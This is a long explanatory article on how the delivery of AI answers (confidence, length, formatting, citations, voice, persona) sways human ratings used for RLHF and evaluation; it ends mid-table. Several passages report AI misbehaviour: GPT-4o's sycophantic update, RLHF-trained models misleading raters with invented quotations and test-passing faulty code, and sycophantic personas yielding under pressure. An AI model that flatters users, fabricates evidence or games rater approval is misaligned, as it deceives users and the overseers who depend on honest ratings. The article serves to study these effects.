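# Protecting human ratings of AI outputs from presentation effects with methods from structured interview research

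## What human ratings of AI are for, and what makes them valid

A human rating of an AI output is a score, label or preference that a person gives to an answer, a summary, a piece of advice or anything else an AI system produces. AI companies collect these ratings to train their models and check how they behave. Raters respond to how an answer reads or sounds as well as to whether it is right, so a fluent, confident or long answer can get a higher rating than its content deserves.

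*Structured Interviews*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes a structured interview as one in which every job candidate answers the same predetermined questions in the same order, and interviewers rate the answers on one scale with common standards for what is acceptable. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well this kind of structure keeps a candidate's polish from swaying interviewers. People who rate AI answers face much the same problem, because a polished answer can sway them too.

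### How people rate, and where the ratings go

In the simplest format, pairwise preference, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses these votes to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes after several months. Other projects ask for an overall score. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of those scored answers, from 1,396 people. Error labels are narrower. The rater marks a particular fault, such as a claim in a summary that the original article does not support.

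A preference or an overall score carries little information about why the rater gave it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a PRISM example in which a participant asked for the name of the South African president. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, with the caveat that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a current source because political positions change. The participant preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more courteous and more cautious. The preference alone does not show which of these qualities decided the choice.

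Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preferences of this kind to train language models. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. First, people compare pairs of responses. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring response. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. During this last stage, the reward model scores responses that no person has read, and any habit it has learned from the raters affects those scores too.

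Ratings are also used to compare finished models and oversee their behaviour. In its September 2026 system card (a safety and capability document) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work it gives to crowd workers. Panels that include domain experts probe the model and use standardised rubrics to score how much help it would give with chemical and biological weapons. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), safety classifiers, the filters that flag harmful text, also depend on human judgment. Developers also use human labels to tune AI judges, which then rate other outputs in place of people.

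In April 2025, OpenAI's use of human ratings went wrong in both training and checking. It updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. As a last check before launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Because several changes were made at once, the thumbs data are only one possible cause, but the episode is still a reason for caution about using what people like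 both to train a model and to test it.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much ratings agree across raters or occasions. Validity is how well they track the quality someone wants to measure. As Petersen stresses in *Validity*, validity belongs to a particular use of the scores, so the same scores can be more valid for one purpose than for another. For example, a count of thumbs-up may be quite a good measure of what users enjoy but a bad measure of which answers are true.

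Even reliability is often modest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters, on 7-point scales for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, they computed weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.50 for accuracy and only 0.31 for coherence. Raters gave the identical accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but they gave so many sevens that much of this agreement could be chance. Individual raters can also be inconsistent. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they scored the same item again after a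 short interval.

Many developers do not report agreement statistics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found no such statistics in most of their methodology sections.

Even if ratings agree, they may not be valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater may give nearly the same scores every time without measuring what the developer intended.

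To test whether ratings are valid, a researcher compares them with a reference standard, which is the best available independent measure of true quality. This could be careful expert checking, or errors that the researcher has planted in the answers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that abstract qualities have no directly observable and universally agreed scores, so a reference standard for them can't be perfect. Planted errors come closest because the researcher knows where they are, but they only test whether raters catch errors of that kind.

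The halo effect, a well-known threat to validity, occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one salient quality, influences the scores on other criteria (the stated qualities that raters score, such as factual accuracy). Elangovan and colleagues apply the idea to fluent text, which feels true because it is easy to read, so raters may score it as accurate. In their sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, 9 used agree–disagree scales to judge the factual correctness and completeness of AI output. These scales record raters' perceptions, so they are open to this error.

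Asking for separate scores helps only in part. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, draw on two decades of machine translation research, where raters who had separate scales for fluency and adequacy still gave correlated scores. The summary ratings show a similar pattern. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report an average internal consistency of 0.85 (out of a maximum of 1) across the four scales, and take this as support for treating the four as signs of one underlying quality. That may be right, since good summaries may be good in several ways at once, but a halo effect would produce the same number.

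A presentation effect is a change in a rating caused by how an answer is delivered when the quality being rated is unchanged. Suppose someone asks how to hard-boil an egg. One answer reads, "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water." Another reads, "Happy to help! Just boil it for ten minutes, then pop it into cold water." The instructions are identical, so if raters score the cheerful version higher for accuracy, the difference is a presentation effect.

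### A model of a single rating

A simple equation keeps these influences apart:

rating = true quality + weight × presentation + rater severity + random error

True quality is where the answer stands on the criterion. Presentation is the amount of some feature of delivery, such as confidence or length, and the weight is the number of points a rater adds or subtracts for each unit of it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes a preference as a set of quality dimensions with a weight on each, and ideally the irrelevant dimensions have weights near zero. In practice, their weights can be far from zero. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, they found that ratings tracked an answer's length, its layout and any wording typical of a refusal. This link was no weaker than the one between ratings and the qualities participants were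 asked about, as estimated from the text. Their data are observational, and a longer answer may also be more informative, so this association does not by itself prove a presentation effect. Experiments that change the wording and hold the content fixed give better evidence.

Rater severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower or higher than other raters; in this equation a harsh rater has a negative value. Two models of identical quality can get different averages because harsher raters scored one of them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated severity with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, and adjusted the scores for it. On raw averages, a conventionally trained system led the AI models. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback overtook it, along with the human-written reference summaries. This shows that a ranking can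 depend on who did the rating. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept and had to fit the Rasch model separately for each system, so the new order needs confirming on more data.

Random error is whatever is left, such as a lapse of attention or a wavering choice between a 4 and a 5.

Averaging over raters deals with these terms very differently. Random error shrinks as raters are added, in proportion to the square root of their number, provided their errors are independent. Severity shrinks too if answers go to many raters at random, and it drops out of a comparison altogether when the same people score both answers. A pairwise preference has this advantage built in. Subtract one rater's score for answer B from the same rater's score for answer A, and what remains is

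difference in quality + weight × difference in presentation + random error

For the two egg answers the difference in quality is zero, which leaves the presentation effect and chance.

Averaging across raters cancels out the presentation term if some raters like long answers and others dislike them about as much. But when most raters lean the same way, the error is a shared bias, and adding more raters makes the estimate of that bias more precise without reducing it.

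Shared bias can even make ratings look better. Write V(quality), V(presentation) and V(error) for the variance of each term, meaning how much it varies over a set of ratings. Assume that presentation varies independently of quality and that all raters have the same weight and the same severity. The correlation between two raters is then

[V(quality) + weight² × V(presentation)] / [V(quality) + weight² × V(presentation) + V(error)]

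and the correlation between one rating and true quality is the square root of

V(quality) / [V(quality) + weight² × V(presentation) + V(error)]

If V(quality) and V(error) are both 1 and presentation has no weight, raters' scores correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.71 with true quality. If presentation also contributes a variance of 1, agreement between raters rises to 0.67, but the correlation with true quality falls to 0.58. A shared taste for confident prose makes raters agree more, so a developer who watches only agreement would think the ratings had improved.

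A reward model can't learn a pattern from random rating errors, but if raters consistently give extra credit for confidence or length, it can learn that pattern, and fine-tuning then pushes the language model towards confident or long answers. Saphra and colleagues similarly argue that raters put fluency ahead of factuality when a single scale has to cover both, and that the resulting models do the same.

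The equation does not show that its weights may change with the topic. A confident tone, for example, probably counts for more when the rater cannot check the facts. The equation also assumes that there is one true quality to find. On contested questions, as both Saphra and colleagues and Ghafouri and colleagues insist, people may disagree because they hold different values, and averaging their ratings then blends their views without revealing a true quality.

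### When presentation is part of the quality

Some aspects of an answer's presentation are part of its quality. A beginner who asks how compound interest works is better served by plain words and a small example than by a dense paragraph with the same facts. Elangovan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to trivialise fluency. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that adjusting the site's votes for length and formatting changed the ranking, but they accept that people's preferences properly cover how something is said. The adjusted ranking is therefore not necessarily more accurate, since the extra length and formatting may have helped the reader.

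Whether a feature of an output is relevant has to be decided separately for each criterion. Clear prose, for example, should raise a summary's coherence score but not affect its accuracy score. Under OpenAI's instructions for rating summaries, raters judged coherence by whether the summary was easy to understand by itself. They judged accuracy only by whether its statements matched the source, and a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score no more than 5 out of 7.

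Statements of uncertainty need more care, because they look like tone but are partly content. "It opened in 1932" and "it probably opened in 1932, but I am not certain" make different claims. If the system has weak grounds for the date, the hedged version is more honest and a rater should credit it. If the grounds are solid, the hedge slightly understates how reliable the date is. Raters should therefore judge whether the confidence expressed matches the chance of being right, because treating all hedges alike would either penalise honesty or reward boilerplate. In the South African example, the caveat about the model's last update was true and useful, but it is more debatable whether the advice to verify with the latest sources added anything.

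Users also want different things. Chen and colleagues found that participants who wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who wanted longer answers gave it more. For these people, length was at least partly a real preference. But liking something is weak evidence that it helps. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level design, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single level.

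In the equation, presentation that serves the answer's purpose counts as true quality, and only the rest belongs in the presentation term. Reasonable people will disagree about where to draw that line. Wallach and colleagues recommend debating what a concept should cover separately from how to measure it, so that users and other outsiders can take part. Otherwise the choice is made within the scoring instructions, where few people outside the project will notice it.

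## How wording, confidence and length sway raters of written answers

Answers that sound different usually differ in content too, which makes presentation effects hard to isolate. A researcher can rewrite one answer so that only its delivery changes, or let the content vary and check it independently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) took the second approach in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They varied how confident AI answers sounded, had crowd workers look for errors in them, and then checked a sample themselves. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are out of date, but people may still react to confident writing in the same way.

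### What an overall score leaves out

Their first experiment used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the reference texts that came with the datasets. One group of crowd workers marked each text yes or no for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- going beyond a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
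- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency, meaning that the answer misrepresents information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The two groups produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

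Separating the two groups mattered because looking for particular faults changed what workers thought of the whole answer. The workers who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end, and in almost every case their scores tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did.

Hosking and colleagues then used the error marks to predict the other group's overall scores. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Four of the ten error types had no measurable weight, probably because they appeared in fewer than 1% of texts. Raters can see a refusal at a glance but may have to look up a fact. The workers also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). The low weight on factual errors also depends on which ones the crowd noticed, and the second experiment showed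 that the crowd missed most of them.

### The mismatched-answer check

Some pairs contained a decoy, an answer the same model had written for a different request. If the request was to summarise one news story, for example, the decoy might summarise another. Raters scored the decoy below its partner more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They also correctly marked it down for relevance and for inconsistency with the request.

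Raters also marked decoys as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the request. Their instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and included the example of a correct but irrelevant answer, which should pass on both factuality and contradiction.

Unlike correlated scores alone, this is direct evidence of a halo effect. The same model wrote both answers, so there was no reason to expect more false statements in the decoys on average. Their poor fit to the request seems to have lowered raters' opinion of everything else about them.

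Raters may have misunderstood the question. A true statement about one product is false as a description of another, so a careless rater might have marked it false. This explains the self-contradiction marks less well, though some raters may have counted contradicting the request as a contradiction. The check is also an extreme case, because an entirely off-topic answer makes a terrible impression. The halo effect could be much smaller between two relevant answers of slightly different quality.

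### Confidence and missed errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added style instructions to the models' prompts. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for simple language, as if for a child, and a fourth for complex language and technical terms. A fifth set of answers had no style instruction. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions. Separate groups of raters marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The experiment produced 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations.

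An instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the three researchers labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves and used these labels as the reference standard. The table shows the share of answers marked with each error type, excluding refusals.

| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
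|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd found fewer factual errors than the researchers in every version, but the gap was far larger for assertive answers. The crowd also wrongly judged assertive answers to be about a third as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error, when the researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones.

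The gap widens partly because raters who miss a fixed share of errors will miss more when there are more to find. But the share also changed. The crowd flagged factual errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, 21% for answers with no style instruction and only 9% for assertive answers. These ratios do not show whether both groups flagged the same answers, and some of the errors the crowd flagged in cautious answers may have been false alarms.

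Language complexity had no comparable effect. The crowd found factual errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, and both rates were lower than the researchers' by a similar proportion.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). The correlation for assertiveness is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors because, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, good answers may sound more assured. The researchers also asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a better answer ought to be more persuasive.

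The experiment did not fully separate tone from content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin. The same model gave a recipe when given the assertive instruction. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and because the figures leave out refusals, the cautious and assertive results cover somewhat different sets of requests.

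The reference standard also has limits. The researchers knew what they were testing and accept that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples were spread over five versions, which leaves about 60 for each. The reported percentages are consistent with about 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the true rates are quite uncertain. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the crowd's failure to notice most errors in assertive answers.

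### Training a model on what raters approve

If raters approve of confident writing, a model trained on their approval might learn to sound convincing faster than it learns to be right. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. They called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

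In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by comparing models before and after training. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

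The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a task-specific reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments. They had too little human data to do the same for programming. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

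The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. All the raters earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an output came from before or after training.

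Training raised approval in all three set-ups but barely changed correctness. The table also shows the false-approval rate, which is how often raters accepted a wrong output.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | False approval before → after | All rating errors before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
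| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters in the second set-up ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. They weren't trying less hard. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540).

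The raters' comments help to explain the change. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which helped raters spot its errors. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that looked authoritative. These changes include false content as well as presentation, so the false-approval rates measure how easily raters can be fooled in general, and only partly how much delivery sways them.

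A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce this result. The critique found that the code cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model in training could not have worked out the answer. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

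The critics reran the general-reward set-up with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original study. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the reward models' information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either.

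The critique weakens the claim about training more than the claim about raters. The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups, and they accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Real raters did approve more wrong answers once the arguments became more convincing. The false-approval rates are useful evidence of that effect, but not of how often well-run training produces such arguments.

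### Newer evidence on confidence

Statements of uncertainty have a large effect on people's judgments. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them during a joint task. When the researchers added hedges to only the wrong contributions, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, and people rated them 17 points less likely to be correct. Acceptance of correct contributions, which had no hedges, hardly changed.

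In a second version, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct contributions. Acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Hedging reduced acceptance of correct contributions at least as much as it did for wrong ones. However, the numbers are small, and accepting a partner's contribution is not the same as rating an answer.

Hedges are a poor guide to errors in current models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The wording scored 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raters therefore have a weak reason to mark down a hedged answer, but they are mistaken if they take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

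The same data suggest that the assertive answers of 2023 exaggerate the everyday problem. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were openly assertive. Most were plainly worded statements, closer to the answers that Hosking and colleagues collected with no style instruction. But even in those uninstructed answers, crowd raters marked factual errors only about a fifth as often as the researchers did.

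### Newer evidence on length

Older work found a fairly consistent preference for longer answers. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with word count until repetition became a problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several preference datasets and concludes that raters tend to choose the longer response.

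Users also preferred longer answers on Search Arena, a public site where people compare AI systems that can search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the site with a model that relates differences between two answers to each one's odds of winning. Being one unit longer on their normalised length scale multiplied an answer's odds by about 1.4, which would raise an even chance of winning to 58%. The effect was about half as large for simple factual questions. Users seem to want less padding when they need a single fact, so at least part of the preference for length depends on the task.

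These are correlations, and a longer answer may contain more useful information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest the same. In one example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality". They tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 answer pairs per feature.

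On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version. The correlation between the features and human choice was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model. The general preference for length did not appear when the extra words added nothing. However, most of these raters also had to explain each choice in writing, and their instructions stressed careful, detailed reasons. Casual voters on a public site have no such requirements, so the different result could reflect the raters' care as well as the controlled content.

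In one large set of expert ratings, length made little difference. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for how much unique content each answer had, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in relative length changed an answer's chance of winning by −1.2 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Unique content raised it by 4.2 points.

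### Newer evidence on formatting and citations

Newer experiments find that raters prefer lists but show little preference for formatting as a whole. In the controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, lists were an exception to the generally negative pattern, and people favoured them about as often as the reward models did. When only one of two answers in those models' training data had a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small human test of markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text. Two annotators compared 30 pairs and chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, a result that could easily be chance in so small a sample. Four of the five AI judges tested on the same pairs favoured markdown by 17 to 40 points more than the humans did.

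Citations can make an answer look well supported when it isn't. Miroyan and colleagues used an automated check on about 800 conversations to see whether cited web pages supported the claims attached to them. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as many (0.273). Users apparently gave credit for citations without opening them, although heavily cited answers may also have been better in other ways.

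The researchers studied by Hou and colleagues showed the opposite preference. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while citing a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second set of only 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators also preferred fewer but more varied citations, and they penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Both groups had access to the cited sources and probably knew how to judge them.

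A weak preference among raters can matter once a reward model has learned it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, earlier experiments found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the ratings. The reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues also relied on jargon and vagueness far more than people did.

### Does processing fluency explain these effects?

Elangovan and colleagues attribute the appeal of fluent text to processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in information. In the psychology research they cite, repetition and familiarity also make statements easier to process, and so more likely to seem true. They also note that attractive design influences users most at first or in one-off tests, while usefulness matters more over time. Most ratings of AI answers are one-off judgments, so ease of processing may have its strongest influence on them.

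An experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) fits this explanation well. Participants read a cautious and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either as first written or after AI models had repeatedly rewritten them. They found the rewritten versions more credible and their level of confidence more appropriate. The average rating for appropriateness rose from 3.72 to 4.74 for the cautious text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive one. The rewriting made the cautious text more assertive, which could explain its higher rating, but the assertive text mainly became more polished.

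Other results fit less well with the idea that ease of reading makes claims seem true. In the 2023 experiment, raters found slightly more errors in simple answers than in complex ones, when the idea would lead us to expect noticeably fewer. Complex answers also tended to get higher overall scores. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programs that misled raters were harder to read than those the model wrote before training. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on a few tests, which the faulty programs passed. The decoys in the mismatched-answer check were presumably about as fluent as other answers from the same model, yet raters thought them less accurate.

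Fluency also does not easily explain the effect of confidence. Adding "I think" to a sentence barely affects how easy it is to read, but in the first version of the 2026 collaboration experiment, hedges cut acceptance of wrong contributions by about 25 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge, as they often do when judging other people.

Hosking and colleagues suggest a broader explanation that fits more of the evidence. Checking facts takes effort, so raters rely on shortcuts such as ease of reading, a confident tone, a row of citations, a program that passes two tests, or a general impression that the answer is bad. If so, presentation should matter less when answers are easy to check and raters have the time, knowledge and sources to do it. Results from researchers judging scientific answers are consistent with this, but those raters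 differed from ordinary users in too many other ways to be sure. A direct test would show the same answers to similar raters and vary only how easily they could check them.

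## How voice, persona and agreement sway people judging AI

People may like an assistant without trusting it, and they may accept a wrong answer from one they dislike. Studies often mix liking, trust and acceptance of wrong answers. Liking covers which assistant people prefer to talk to and how satisfied they are with it. Trust is how reliable they think it is. Accepting a wrong answer means adopting it or marking it as correct. A thumbs-up may mostly reflect liking, whereas a rating of factual accuracy is useful only if raters reject wrong answers.

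### Voice

An AI agent's voice changes how much people like it, even when the words stay the same. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), 654 listeners heard pairs of agents speak the same customer-service reply. The voices came from six commercial speech systems, and in a second study one voice in each pair was that of the actor who had first improvised the reply. About half the listeners judged which agent sounded more like a real person, and the rest judged which one they would rather talk to.

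Listeners chose a synthetic voice over the human actor in 19% of the human-likeness comparisons but in 36% of the preference comparisons. One speech system had a 68% chance of beating an average rival on human-likeness but a 49% chance on preference. The spread among voices from the same system was about three-quarters as large as the spread between systems. If a developer gives each of two AI models a single voice and asks users which model they prefer, their answers may partly reflect which voice they prefer.

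People may like a voice without following its advice. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and chose again. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance, so the content did not depend on the voice.

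Across 648 trials, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when the AI confirmed it. The researchers detected no difference between the two voices in how often participants switched, how their confidence changed or how long they took to decide. Yet participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy. Competence was the only quality on which the voices' ratings did not differ, and it may matter most to someone deciding whether to take advice.

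This null result is more certain for confidence than for switching. The voices' effects on confidence differed by 0.05 points, and the 95% interval excludes a difference of more than about a third of a point. The interval for switching is extremely wide, mainly because people changed their minds in only 4 of the 324 trials in which the AI agreed with them. Participants also rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a more lifelike voice might have had more influence.

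The participants were a convenience sample. Sixteen joined at an event for a slice of pizza, the others came from the researchers' extended networks, and 85% were under 35. More importantly for ratings, the researchers did not designate any diagnosis as correct. The 45.7% therefore measures how much the AI influenced people, and some of those changes may have been improvements.

Other experiments did find that voice affected choices. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked 101 people which meal in each of four pairs sounded more appealing. For 73 of them, a lifelike neural voice read one option and an older type of synthetic voice read the other. These participants favoured the meals read by the neural voice (p = 0.033), but gave voice the lowest average rank among seven possible influences on their choices.

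The statistical test seems to have counted each participant twice, once for the meals they chose and once for the meals they passed over, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The older voice was also slower, at 100 words a minute compared with 150 or 180, so it may have been harder to follow. Even if the effect is real, choosing between two pleasant meals is a low-stakes decision with no right answer, so a nice voice could easily sway it.

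*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether voice makes people accept false information. The experiment, conducted in Mandarin, used synthetic female voices with different tones, including authoritative, friendly and urgent ones. In a question-answering task designed to lead listeners towards false information, an authoritative voice raised selection of the targeted option from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, selection rose from 2.9% to 61.7%. These effects are large, but the main study had only 36 participants, so they need replication.

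Studies comparing voice and text have had mixed results. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. Participants formed a better opinion of the brand when a voice agent adjusted its intonation to what they already knew than when the agent used text. But in *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), a pre-registered experiment with 450 people, participants found the text assistant more human-like, which was associated with more positive attitudes to the brand. Listening took more mental effort and could make people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, by Voorveld and Araujo, the 180 participants also considered on-screen recommendations the most persuasive.

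Better speech synthesis might explain why the 2024 experiment favoured voice, but the products and tasks differed too. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, in political persuasion tests, conversations with OpenAI's voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with people did. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion and the text version marginally medium. That model is now old, so its results are weak evidence of how persuasive current voices are.

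These voice studies measured preferences, attitudes and choices, and none asked people to rate the quality of spoken answers. With text, the pace of delivery can affect quality ratings. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people AI-written text appearing on the screen at different speeds. Participants rated the text's quality highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, and lower at 160 and 6,000. A voice's pace could plausibly affect ratings in the same way, though listeners may react differently from readers.

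### Persona

A persona is the character an AI system keeps up during a conversation, such as a frank critic or a warm supporter. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of one model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation:

- The objective persona judged claims on their merits, disagreed respectfully when appropriate and held its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.
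- The baseline had no persona instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic persona supported the user and criticised only very gently.
- The strongly sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy and gave way when the user pushed back.

Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human participants. The versions were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models answer truthfully, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a different answer. Accuracy after this pressure ranged from 8.7% to 81.9% across the versions.

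Next, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas and rated that persona on five-point scales. The proposals were a four-day working week, stronger moderation of social media and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows how many points higher the other personas scored than the objective persona on respect and satisfaction, after statistical adjustment.

| Persona | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
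|---|---|---|---|---|
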